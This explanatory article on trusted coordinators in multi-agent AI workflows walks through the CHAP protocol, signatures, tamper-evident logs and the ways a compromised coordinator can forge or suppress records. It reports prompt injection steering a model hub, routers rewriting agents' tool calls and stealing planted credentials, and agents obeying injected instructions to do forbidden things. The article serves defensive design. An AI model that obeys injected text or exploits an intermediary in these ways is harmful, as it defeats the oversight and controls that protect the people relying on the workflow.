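# Trusted coordinators in multi-agent workflows and the cryptographic means of holding them to account

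## Agents, coordinators, signatures and logs

In a system where several AI agents and people work together, a coordinator is the service that receives every message, checks it against the rules about who may do what, passes it on and keeps the record. Typical settings include customer support, insurance claims and code review. A coordinator is convenient because one program applies the rules and one record holds the full history of a case, but participants must trust whoever controls it. In the simplest version, that party can drop a message, alter it or rewrite the record afterwards, and the other participants may have nothing to compare the record with.

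Cryptography supplies partial remedies, most of them older than AI agents. Senders can sign their own messages, and the log can be structured so that later edits are detectable. Outside services can issue receipts for what the log held on a given day, and independent witnesses can check that entries have only been added. Applying these tools to agents is a newer problem. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents can "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

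### Agents and workflows

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do next and then does it. Booth and colleagues describe agents as systems that can pursue complex goals by deciding and acting for themselves, with limited human supervision. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* divides an agent into three parts: a language model that does the reasoning, tools through which it acts, and instructions on how to behave. The tools matter most for security because they let an agent do more than give a customer a wrong answer. An agent with a payment tool, for example, can send the customer money.

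A multi-agent workflow is a piece of work that several agents carry out by exchanging messages, usually with people and ordinary programs taking some of the steps. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* uses "workflow" more narrowly, for systems in which predefined code fixes the path, as opposed to agents that control their own decisions. A workflow with a coordinator tends to mix the two. For example, the rule that a large credit needs a vote is fixed code, but the agent drafting the reply to the customer chooses which records to look up.

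Two open standards cover much of the messaging. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent finds and uses outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) defines how agents find one another, hand over tasks and return results.

Both protocols are in wide use. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits when it announced its July 2026 specification. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, hosts both protocols. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents delegate work based on the card.

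Neither protocol is designed to record which person approved what. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter of the cloud data company Eon reports that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A again. This information is outside the protocol's scope, so something else has to supply it.

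### The coordinator and CHAP

The main documented design for filling it is the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), which Shahid, Suttie and Black of the company Brightbeam AI published as a version 0.2 draft in June 2026. CHAP organises work into workspaces, each with its own members, tasks, rules, coordinator and single log. Participants, whether human or software, send the coordinator messages called envelopes. Each envelope contains the sender, the recipient, the time, the method (such as "assign a task" or "approve"), the content and, where the workspace uses them, a signature. The coordinator checks each envelope, passes on the ones it accepts and appends them to the log.

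A coordinator in this sense is a fixed program that applies rules. It is easily confused with an orchestrator, which is a language model that splits a job into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. Willison's *Building effective agents* lists that arrangement among the common patterns for combining model calls. Security depends on keeping the two separate. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same message in the same circumstances, so a tester can run it on a thousand old messages and see whether it follows the policy. A language model's answer depends on all the text before it, including text that a stranger wrote. If a customer's email contains the line "the manager has already approved this credit", a model may treat it as true. Engineers call this type of attack prompt injection. A coordinator can ignore the email, because it needs only the sender, the method,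 the amount and the limit. An orchestrator can still take part in the workflow, but the coordinator checks the tasks it hands out just as it checks any other participant's messages.

Fixed rules do not make a coordinator trustworthy, because the program may have bugs, an intruder may take over the machine, and the operator can change the code. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator is "not a trust-free oracle" and that in a minimal deployment it is simply a service that everyone trusts. Participant signatures, linked log entries and outside receipts make it harder for a bad coordinator to alter the record unnoticed, but the operator must still run it securely.

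All of these protections are optional. CHAP has a small core and a set of add-ons called profiles, and signing and outside receipts each have their own profile. According to the project's own page, Brightbeam AI's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a new workspace starts with only the core and the human review profile unless its owner names others. A team that installs the software and keeps the default profiles therefore gets a coordinator without participant signatures.

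CHAP is also young. The same page now describes version 0.3, still a public draft, and warns that minor releases may break existing systems until version 1.0. The two working implementations, in TypeScript and Python, both come from Brightbeam's own repository. Shahid and colleagues list a third implementation by an independent team and comparative studies in real workplaces as future work. CHAP is best read as a careful statement of how such a system should behave, with little evidence so far of how one performs under attack. MPAC, a protocol with a package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, also has a coordinator but focuses more on detecting and settling conflicts between agents' plans.

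### A refund from complaint to payment

Shahid and colleagues include a sample log that is a good running example. A customer writes that an order arrived broken and asks for a refund. An agent, the triage bot, drafts a reply that includes a credit. Alice, a human reviewer, edits the draft and changes the credit. Two more people, Bob and Carol, approve the new figure, and a second agent pays it. The log has 15 entries, numbered 2012 to 2026; these are positions in the log, not years.

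The original gives no amounts, so suppose the bot proposes a $40 credit and Alice raises it to $120. If a single reviewer may grant no more than $100, her change triggers a vote.

| Entry | Sender | Method | What happens (dollar amounts are illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Alice | task.assign | Gives the customer's ticket to the triage bot |
| 2013 | Triage bot | task.accept | Accepts the task |
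| 2014 | Triage bot | task.start | Starts work |
| 2015 | Triage bot | whisper.ask | Asks Alice: refund or replacement? |
| 2016 | Alice | whisper.answer | Answers: refund, as the customer requested |
| 2017 | Triage bot | task.complete | Submits a draft reply with a $40 credit, citing the records it consulted through MCP |
| 2018 | Coordinator | review.request | Asks Alice to review the draft |
| 2019 | Alice | decide.override | Changes the tone and raises the credit to $120 |
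| 2020 | Coordinator | deliberate.open | Opens a vote, since $120 exceeds the $100 limit |
| 2021 | Bob | deliberate.vote | Votes yes |
| 2022 | Carol | deliberate.vote | Votes yes |
| 2023 | Coordinator | deliberate.close | Closes the vote as approved |
| 2024 | Coordinator | task.assign | Tells the paying agent to issue the credit |
| 2025 | Paying agent | task.complete | Reports the transaction number of the $120 credit |
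| 2026 | Coordinator | notify.message | Tells Alice that the final reply has gone out |

CHAP represents an edit like Alice's new figure in entry 2019 as a list of exact changes, with a hash of the draft she started from and a reason in her own words. In a similar sample record, her reason is that the tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years. An auditor can then see the bot's version, Alice's version and why they differ, whereas an ordinary ticketing system might keep only the final text.

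The sender column lists the coordinator for five of the 15 messages, including entry 2024, the instruction to move the money. Alice, Bob and Carol never address the paying agent. Unless that agent also receives and checks their messages, it has only the coordinator's word that a vote took place.

### What a hash lets a reader check

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file or message of any length into a short string of fixed length. CHAP's sample envelopes use SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. SHA-256 was designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, or to construct an input that matches a hash chosen in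 advance.

A hash therefore lets a reader check whether two files are identical. Suppose Alice records the hash of the bot's draft when she reviews it. A year later, someone hands her a file and says it is that draft. She computes the file's hash and compares it with the one she recorded. If they match, she has the same draft down to the last character. If they differ, something has changed, but the hash doesn't show what changed, when, or who changed it. Even an extra space counts as a change, so CHAP's signing rules first put every envelope into one standard layout.

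Anyone can also compute a hash, so a match between a record and the hash stored with it does not prove that the record is unaltered. If the operator of the coordinator changes $120 to $1,200 in the stored record, recomputes the hash and saves it alongside, the two will still match. Alice's check worked only because she kept her copy of the hash where the operator could not change it. A hash also does not always hide the data it was computed from. If the data is just a dollar amount, a laptop can hash every whole number up to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches.

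### What a signature lets a reader check

A digital signature lets others detect the operator's change. Alice's software generates two matching keys. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Signing combines the private key with a message to produce a short string, which is 64 bytes long in Ed25519, the scheme that CHAP uses. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether somebody holding Alice's private key signed exactly this message. If the operator changes $120 to $1,200, the check fails, and without Alice's private key the operator cannot produce a new signature that passes.

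A valid signature does not prove that the key belongs to Alice. Someone must first have checked her identity and tied the key to her name, and a thief who copies the key can sign just as well as she does. The signature also does not prove that the time in the message is correct, since her software supplies it, or that she read what she signed. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP does not protect against a person who approves a draft unread or an agent that invents a citation. Both would produce valid signatures. A signature also covers only its own message, so if the coordinator discards Carol's signed "no", the signatures on the other messages remain valid.

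A name in the log is even weaker evidence without a signature, because an unsigned line reading "Alice approved" is strictly a statement by whatever program wrote it. PyPI's *chap-ag2* page documents a connector between CHAP and the agent framework AG2, with a function for copying in decisions that people made in another program. The function writes "approve" in the reviewer's name. According to the documentation, the coordinator then has no signature from that person and no evidence of what they saw beyond what the calling code supplies. Brightbeam's software labels such entries and refuses to create them in workspaces where people must sign.

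### What a log adds

A log is the ordered record of the messages the coordinator accepted. Order matters in the refund case because the vote authorises the payment only if it closes first, and a later vote could be used to hide an unauthorised payment. Engineers call a log append-only when new entries go at the end and old ones never change. On an ordinary database, the operator can only promise this, because an administrator with the right password can change old entries.

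The usual way to make a breach visible is to build hashes into the log, for example by including in each entry the hash of the previous one. The latest hash, called the log head, then commits to everything before it. Brightbeam AI states that verification will expose an altered entry provided that a recent head is kept where the operator can't change it, which is the same condition that applies to a single hash. One way to meet it is to get a receipt for the head from an outside service.

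Even a perfect log records only messages. Entry 2025, for example, holds a transaction number that the paying agent reported, but confirming that the customer received the $120 requires checking the bank's records.

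## Why messages are routed through one coordinator

With a coordinator, each rule needs to be implemented correctly in only one place. In the refund case, a single reviewer may grant at most $100. Without a coordinator, the paying agent would have to store that limit and the list of who may vote on larger credits, collect the votes from Bob and Carol, and check whether they suffice. Every other agent that acts on approvals would need the same logic. If the company lowered the limit to $80, it would have to update all of them, and any agent it missed would still accept one reviewer's approval for a $95 credit. A coordinator would apply the new limit to every message after a single update.

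### Links, order and scattered logs

If any of 20 participants may need to message any other, they form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each pair needs a connection, a way to check the other side's identity and a plan for failed deliveries. With a hub, 20 connections are enough. For 100 participants, the figures are 4,950 and 100. This comparison somewhat overstates the hub's advantage, since in most workflows many pairs never talk (the triage bot has no reason to message Carol, for example). But a new participant needs only one connection, to the hub, whoever they work with.

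The single order of events probably matters more. Suppose all 20 participants keep their own logs and Carol's clock runs three minutes fast. She votes at 10:00, but her log records 10:03, and the paying agent issues the credit at 10:01. An auditor comparing the two logs will conclude that the agent paid before the vote. In a shared log, Carol's vote is entry 2022 and the payment instruction is entry 2024, whatever the clocks showed. The coordinator numbers messages in the order it accepts them. People may have sent them in a different order, but the order of acceptance determines whether the payment had approval when the instruction went out.

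Separate logs also make it hard to find all the evidence for one decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this evidence fragmentation. Each agent keeps records in its own format, with no shared identifier for the decision the agents made together. The records tend to show what happened but not why it was allowed, because the reasons were in a prompt that the system discarded after the task. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe a similar gap in the screens people use to review what agents did. When a chain of tool calls crosses from one agent to another, each agent's view shows only its own part, and no view shows the whole. They compiled their list of threats with an AI model and had a specialist review it, so this is a plausible failure with no estimate of how often it occurs.

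The framework in *MAS-Lab* (2026) joins events from separate agent systems into one trace without a coordinator, by attaching shared identifiers to them. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) lists the minimum such a trace needs, including the task, the event that led to each step, the accountable party and the result of any verification. Shared identifiers work as long as every participant always records the right ones. A coordinator writes the entries itself, so they have the same form even when an agent is careless. It can do this only for messages that pass through it, which usually excludes an agent's calls to outside tools.

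### What the coordinator checks, in order

Shahid and colleagues give the acceptance procedure in pseudocode, as guidance rather than a binding part of the standard. The refused messages below are illustrations based on the refund case.

| Step | What the coordinator checks | A message it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Message shape | The envelope is readable and has the required fields | An edit with no sender |
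| Workspace | The workspace exists and is active | An edit for a workspace that closed last week |
| Method | The core or an active profile defines the method | An override where the review profile is off |
| Sender | The sender is a known participant, unless the message is a request to join | A vote from a contractor who has left |
| Recipient | The recipient is valid for this method and workspace | A task for an agent in another workspace |
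| Authority | The sender's role and permissions cover the action | The triage bot approving its own draft |
| Freshness and replay | The message is recent and has not arrived before | A second copy of Bob's vote |
| Signature, if the workspace uses signing | The signature fits the message and a valid key of the sender | An edit in which $120 became $1,200 on the way |
| Transition rules | The task or vote can make this move from its present state | A vote that arrives after voting has closed |
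| Policy | The workspace's mode and policy allow the action | A switch to production where the ceiling is trial |

The replay check stops someone who has captured Carol's "yes" from submitting it again. Each envelope has a unique identifier, and the coordinator must reject any envelope whose identifier it has already seen. Each sender's timestamps must not go backwards, and the envelope must also contain the hash of the latest log entry. Honest repeats also happen, such as when a connection drops and Bob's software resends his vote, so the implementation checklist includes idempotency, meaning that a repeated message has no further effect.

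The coordinator checks authority before it checks the signature, so the authority check relies on the name in the sender field. This does no harm in a workspace with signing, because no message takes effect until it has passed every check. Without signing, the authority check is only as reliable as the login system that let the sender connect, so an intruder who logs in as Alice has Alice's authority.

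The mode in the last row sets how much freedom agents have. In shadow mode, the coordinator records an agent's output without delivering it. In trial mode, people review every result, and in production, the workspace's policy determines which results need review. A company can introduce a new agent by moving it through the three modes in order, and the ceiling prevents anyone from skipping ahead.

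None of these steps checks whether a decision is sensible. Alice's $120 credit passes whether or not the order arrived broken. The log also omits refused messages, although an implementation may keep the errors elsewhere for debugging, so an auditor who reads only the log will not learn that the coordinator rejected a vote.

### Committing the change and the log entry together

Once a message has passed, the coordinator must save the new state of the work and the log entry. Shahid and colleagues call it crucial that the coordinator saves both or neither, which engineers call an atomic commit. Otherwise, a crash between the two saves would leave a log that doesn't match the state of the work.

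Suppose the coordinator marks the vote as approved in its database and crashes before it appends entry 2023. After restarting, it finds an approved vote and sends the instruction to pay. The customer gets the $120, but the log has no record that the vote closed, so a legitimate payment looks unauthorised. If the coordinator instead writes the entry first and crashes before updating the database, the log has an approval but the vote is still open in the database. The coordinator may then close the vote again and issue a second instruction to pay.

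In a small deployment, one relational database can hold both the state and the log, and a single transaction can update both. Larger systems may keep the log in a dedicated service such as Kafka and the current state in a database, where one transaction can't easily span both. Shahid and colleagues accept a "recoverable" commit in that case. Systems commonly do this by writing the log entry first and rebuilding the state from the log after a crash. This suits CHAP because its log is the authoritative record, and software can recompute a task's history from it.

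An atomic commit covers only the coordinator's own storage. The coordinator passes the message on after the commit, so if it crashes in between, entry 2024 can be in the log even though the paying agent never received the instruction. The coordinator then has to resend the instruction, and the paying agent has to check its identifier against those it has already carried out, or the customer may be paid twice and receive $240. The bank transfer is also outside the transaction, so the agent can pay the customer and then crash before it reports the transaction number.

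### CHAP's four deployments

Shahid and colleagues describe four ways to deploy the protocol and recommend the coordinator-mediated one as the default. All participants send their envelopes to the coordinator, which makes it easier to enforce policy, order and monitor messages, and keep the evidence consistent. Shahid and colleagues also consider this deployment the easiest to secure and scale in an early implementation.

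In a peer-to-peer deployment, participants exchange messages directly, so they must agree among themselves on the order of events, who appends what to the log, how to resolve conflicts and how to enforce policy. For the refund, the paying agent, Alice, Bob and Carol would all need to agree on whether the vote had closed. CHAP permits peer-to-peer deployment, but its designers advise against it as a default for early or regulated systems.

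A federated deployment gives each organisation its own workspace and links the workspaces through "bridge" participants, which represent the other side's work locally. If a retailer asks a logistics firm to inspect damaged goods, each company keeps its own rules and log, and the request can travel between them over A2A. Shahid and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to translate one company's policy into another's and how to settle disputes when the two logs disagree.

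The on-premises deployment keeps the coordinator, log, file storage and policy engine in an environment the organisation controls. Participants log in through its existing identity system, and sensitive files stay in separate storage while the log holds references and hashes. This deployment differs from the default mainly in where the machines are and who runs them. A federated system also has a coordinator in each workspace, so peer-to-peer is the only one of the four designs without a coordinator. Shahid and colleagues argue for their default on engineering grounds and report no measurements comparing the four designs.

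### Experiments with a language model at the hub

Most experiments on central coordination put a language model at the hub, so they concern orchestrators more than CHAP-style coordinators. In one of the largest, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with matched computing budgets. Independent agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs, decentralised agents debated one another, and centralised agents reported to an orchestrator that checked their work. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

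| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra reasoning turns | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column is weaker evidence for a hub than it looks. It estimates, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong. They failed 63% of tasks and centralised teams failed about 54%, a ratio of roughly 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect on performance. Centralised teams did no better overall than a single agent, though results ranged from an 81% relative gain in financial analysis to a 50% loss in a planning game.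 The models date from 2025, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

A hub can also spread mistakes. In the simulations and tests of *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors quickly saturated teams built around a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the hub checks the work. A wrong order number, for example, can spread to the whole team unless the orchestrator catches it. Checking can also become less reliable over time. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) links centralised teams with a failure in which the hub's standard for checking gradually drifts out of line with its workers. Decentralised teams were more prone to agents waiting for one another.

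Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a hub makes a team safer. One manager agent divided a job among eight coding agents, which could not message each other. They had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared the team's choice with that of a single agent running the same model, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and set-up.

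The team with a manager did much worse on safety. Its programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only about 1 and 5 with two weaker models. Much of the difference arose because agents kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to find its failures, and to fix the ones they found.

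The researchers then had the manager write a safety specification and share it with every coder before dividing up the work. Across the models, the share of cases caught was about 15 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. It was about 26 points higher when one coder was named safety lead, with authority to change any file, and about 32 points higher with both measures. On its own, the specification helped only modestly and unevenly, though the abstract calls it effective. Having the manager review every submission, or requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, didn't close the gap. A hub therefore seems to add little safety unless somebody is responsible for checking the whole result. All the models were Anthropic's, and the gaps were much smaller on a second task, a news recommender.

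In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) report a clearer advantage for centralisation. Across 77 scenarios, they compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. When the users were researchers sharing a limited computing budget, the single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. But in a clinic-scheduling task, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

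The "coordinator" in that study does all the work itself and reads every user's request, so some of its lead may come from having more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) stress in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that most comparisons mix up the effects of coordination and information. They tested five arrangements on 100 prediction-market questions, with the same model, tools and prompts throughout, and no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

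### Experiments with a fixed gate

There is less evidence for a fixed program at the centre, but it is closer to what CHAP's coordinator does. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, built a gate that an agent's proposal must pass through to become an action. They tested it on information that agents had split between them. For example, one agent might hold "12" and another "34", and a third might join them into the access code 1234 and try to send it to someone who shouldn't have it.

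The system let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions when it examined each piece separately, and none when it examined the pieces together. Permitted uses succeeded in 459 of 480 cases either way, so the combined check didn't work by blocking everything. The same problem can arise with refunds. Three credits of $80 each pass a $100 limit individually, and only a program that receives all three can add them up. A coordinator can do this if its policy checks the total.

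A second test used 24 scenarios in which an agent had a legitimate task and an instruction to do something forbidden, such as forwarding a private email. The agent carried out the forbidden action in 21 scenarios without the gate and in none with it. By the benchmark's measure, the agent did useful work in 9 scenarios without the gate and 21 with it, largely because unwanted side effects had counted against it before. Four scenarios still ended in a state that broke the benchmark's security rules. Zhang and colleagues constructed the cases to study the mechanism, so the results don't measure how often such attacks occur in practice. The gate also let an action through when the system could not identify the protected item involved.

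Paliskara and colleagues found that putting one agent in charge of the final step made almost no difference, but enforcing a simple rule at that step helped a good deal. In their group-ordering task, agents often checked out before reading a message with another user's request. The researchers reran episodes that had failed with Opus 5. Agents honoured the request in 46% of plain reruns, 47% of reruns where only a lead agent could check out, and 73% of reruns where a program blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 5 were 30%, 29% and 62%.

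These results carry over to CHAP only if the coordinator controls the action. In the refund case, the paying agent calls the payment tool itself, so if it holds the tool's password, it can pay a customer without the coordinator's instruction. To get the protection that Zhang and colleagues measured, the company must set up the payment tool to refuse any credit the coordinator hasn't authorised.

### The price of a single hub

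*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, names limited scaling and a single point of failure as the main drawbacks of central orchestration. Scaling is often the lesser problem when the coordinator is a fixed program. If each commit takes 5 milliseconds and the log takes one entry at a time, the coordinator can accept 200 messages a second, enough for about 13 refunds at 15 entries each. A language model that needs several seconds per message would limit throughput far more. CHAP's replay rule may cause some delay, since an envelope must contain the hash of the latest entry. Taken literally, this means that if Bob and Carol vote at the same instant, the second vote to arrive is already out of date and its sender has to submit it again.

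The risk of the coordinator failing is harder to dismiss. A coordinator that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and during that time nobody can assign, review or approve anything through it. Shahid and colleagues suggest running several copies with a shared database or log behind them, so that the system keeps working if one machine fails. If a network fault separates two copies and each goes on accepting messages, their logs diverge, and CHAP has no built-in procedure for agreeing on one version. Designs in which several parties must agree on each entry can handle this, but they are more complex.

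Extra copies under the same management also don't reduce the concentration of power. The coordinator must read the amount to apply the $100 limit, so participants can't encrypt everything they send it. A deployment can keep customer letters or medical files encrypted elsewhere and log only their hashes, but Shahid and colleagues concede that CHAP doesn't yet fully solve confidentiality. Whoever controls the service can still see who asked for what and who approved it. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the prompts and detectors but could not change the policy or the gate. In an ordinary deployment, an administrator can change the policy, the gate and the log.

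## What a faulty or compromised coordinator can do

Whoever controls the coordinator controls what each participant learns about the others. A designer can work out the extent of this power by tracing one message and listing what people trust the coordinator to do at each step. When Carol votes on the $120 credit, she relies on the coordinator to accept her vote, leave its content unchanged and number it in order of arrival. The company relies on it to open a vote whenever a credit exceeds $100 and to add no votes of its own. A year later, an auditor relies on it to have kept the old entries unchanged and to show everyone the same log. The customer relies on it to keep the complaint private and to keep running.

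Each of these can fail. The table below assumes a basic CHAP workspace with no participant signatures and no copy of the log outside the coordinator. Suppression means dropping, delaying or refusing a message that the coordinator should have accepted. Equivocation means showing different parties conflicting versions of the same log.

| Failure | Example from the refund case | Who is harmed | Would anyone notice? |
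|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a message | The coordinator adds a "yes" in Carol's name, though she never voted | The company, and Carol, who appears responsible | Only if Carol reads the log |
| Altering a message in transit | Alice submits a $120 credit and the coordinator passes on $1,200 | The company and Alice | Probably, if Alice sees the final amount |
| Suppression | The coordinator drops Carol's "yes", so the vote never closes | The customer, who waits for the money | Carol might, but it looks like a network fault |
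| Reordering | The coordinator sends the payment instruction before the vote, then logs the vote first | The company | Only if someone compares the log with the bank's times |
| Rewriting past entries | A month later, Alice's $120 becomes $1,200, to explain missing money | Alice and the company | Only someone who kept a copy of the entry |
| Equivocation | Carol sees the "no" she sent, and the auditor sees a "yes" | Carol and the auditor | Only if the two compare what they saw |
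| Misapplying policy | The coordinator uses a limit of $1,000 instead of $100 and skips the vote | The company | Only someone who checks the log against the written policy |
| Leaking content | Someone copies the complaint and the customer's address | The customer | No, because the log and the messages stay the same |
| Stopping | Nobody can edit, vote or pay | Everyone, starting with the customer | Yes, within minutes |

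A company that counts only the incidents people report will find many outages and few leaks, whatever the real numbers are.

A thief who controls the coordinator would combine several of these failures. Suppose he wants $1,200 in his own account. He can open a case for a customer who doesn't exist, write an edit in Alice's name, add votes from Bob and Carol, and tell the paying agent to pay. The agent relies on the coordinator's report of the votes, so it would pay even if he hadn't forged them, but the forged votes will satisfy an auditor. The bank's records won't expose him, because they match the log in showing a payment of $1,200. Alice, Bob and Carol could expose him if they saw the entries in their names, so he shows them a log without that case.

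A sender's record of a message is not enough to prove that the operator suppressed it. Shahid and colleagues consider suppression detectable because the sender keeps this record, but Carol's copy shows only that she wrote a vote. If the operator claims the vote never arrived, she can't use her copy to prove otherwise.

An attacker may also try to switch the protections off. In what Shahid and colleagues call a downgrade, the attacker makes a workspace advertise fewer profiles than its participants support, for example so that they stop signing. CHAP records the list of profiles in the log, and its designers advise rejecting any participant who joins with fewer profiles than the workspace requires. That check doesn't help if a malicious coordinator is the one making it. The participants' own software would then have to refuse to send anything unsigned.

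No single measure deals with every problem in the table. Participant signatures deal with forged and altered messages ("Having participants sign their own messages"), linked log entries deal with rewriting ("Keeping a log that cannot be rewritten unnoticed"), and witnesses deal with equivocation ("Catching a service that shows different histories to different parties"). Suppression, leaks and outages need other measures ("Choosing between detecting misconduct and preventing it").

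### Accidents, intruders, operators and misled models

The same failure can be accidental or deliberate. Even equivocation can happen by accident, when a network fault makes the logs of two copies of the coordinator diverge. Accidents are usually the easiest failures to find because nobody is trying to hide them. If an engineer types a limit of $1,000 instead of $100, credits between $100 and $1,000 go through without a vote, and anyone who reads the log can see that the votes are missing.

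An intruder with an administrator's password can cause any failure in the table until the company shuts them out, but their time and reach are often limited. If last night's backup is on a machine with a different password, comparing it with the live log may reveal what the intruder changed.

A dishonest operator controls the backups as well and knows when the auditors are coming. The operator may also have a reason to change the record long after the event. Suppose a retailer runs the coordinator, promises a customer $120 and pays her $40. The retailer holds the only record of the promise and, if she complains, would gain from changing it. A single employee with administrator access could also change it without the company's knowledge.

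The fourth cause applies only if the company lets a language model do the coordinator's job. A prompt injection, such as the customer's email claiming a manager's approval, could then make the model skip the vote. Nobody would have broken in, the log would correctly record the model's decision, and all signatures and hashes would pass their checks, so cryptography couldn't reveal the mistake. There is little direct evidence on this. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, 2026) describes a related attack on programs that choose which model should answer a request, where extra text at the end of the request steers the program to an expensive model. That attack leads to a larger bill, which is much less serious than an unauthorised payment.

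### Routers that changed what passed through them

The closest evidence on misbehaving coordinators comes from LLM API routers, which give an agent access to models from several providers at one address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router authenticates the caller, chooses an account with a provider, forwards the request, returns the response and records the usage. Many routers also limit how many requests an account can make. A coordinator does much the same for messages between participants, and both can read everything they carry. The connection on each side of a router is encrypted, but the router decrypts the traffic.

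A router carries requests to a model and returns the model's replies, which may include tool calls (instructions for the agent to run a command or use some other tool). Unlike a coordinator, it doesn't decide whether Alice may approve a credit. People often buy access to a router from a stranger because it is cheap or because the official service isn't available in their country, whereas a company is more likely to run its own coordinator. Studies of routers are therefore good evidence of what an intermediary can do unnoticed, but not of how often coordinators misbehave.

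For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones put malicious code into the tool calls they returned. Seventeen routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency.

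Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the full paper's method. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated test environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They counted a planted credential as used only if it led to later activity on Amazon's service. All 17 routers that used one were free of charge.

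Nine out of 428 is about 2%, and the real share in this sample may be higher because some routers hid what they did. One of the nine behaved honestly for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking and the project was written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with ten ordinary requests would have found nothing wrong. A coordinator that passes its acceptance tests could likewise behave differently once it handles large credits. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded routers that large companies run for themselves, so the 2% is weak evidence about those.

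Customers of an honest router can still be exposed, because routers often buy their access from other routers and the customer sees only the first one. Liu and colleagues put their own weakly protected routers online, and other people soon built them into working chains. The traffic that strangers sent through them included 99 credentials from 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking anyone, so a single altered reply could have taken effect at once. CHAP's federated deployment has a similar problem, because a retailer that sends a request to a logistics firm's workspace can't see how the coordinator there handles it.

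In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, but confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses. They chose services that had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, a different market from the one Liu and colleagues studied. They also sent a fixed set of harmless coding and setup questions, which might not have triggered a hidden attack.

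Four of these routers also returned tool calls when the request had switched tools off, which falls under misapplying policy in the table. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Answers from 7 of the 10 cheap routers and 2 of the 10 others differed measurably from the official service's on at least one of the two models, though with so few routers the gap between the two groups could be chance.

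The billing results are the most useful for judging a coordinator's log. For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the official service did. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at six routers, and at all six the charge matched the reported usage to the cent, including one that had reported extra tokens. A customer who compared the invoice with the usage report would have found no error, because both came from the router. Finding the difference required a count from the official service. Wu and colleagues don't accuse anyone of fraud, since a router may add instructions to each request as part of the service.

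### The attack on LiteLLM

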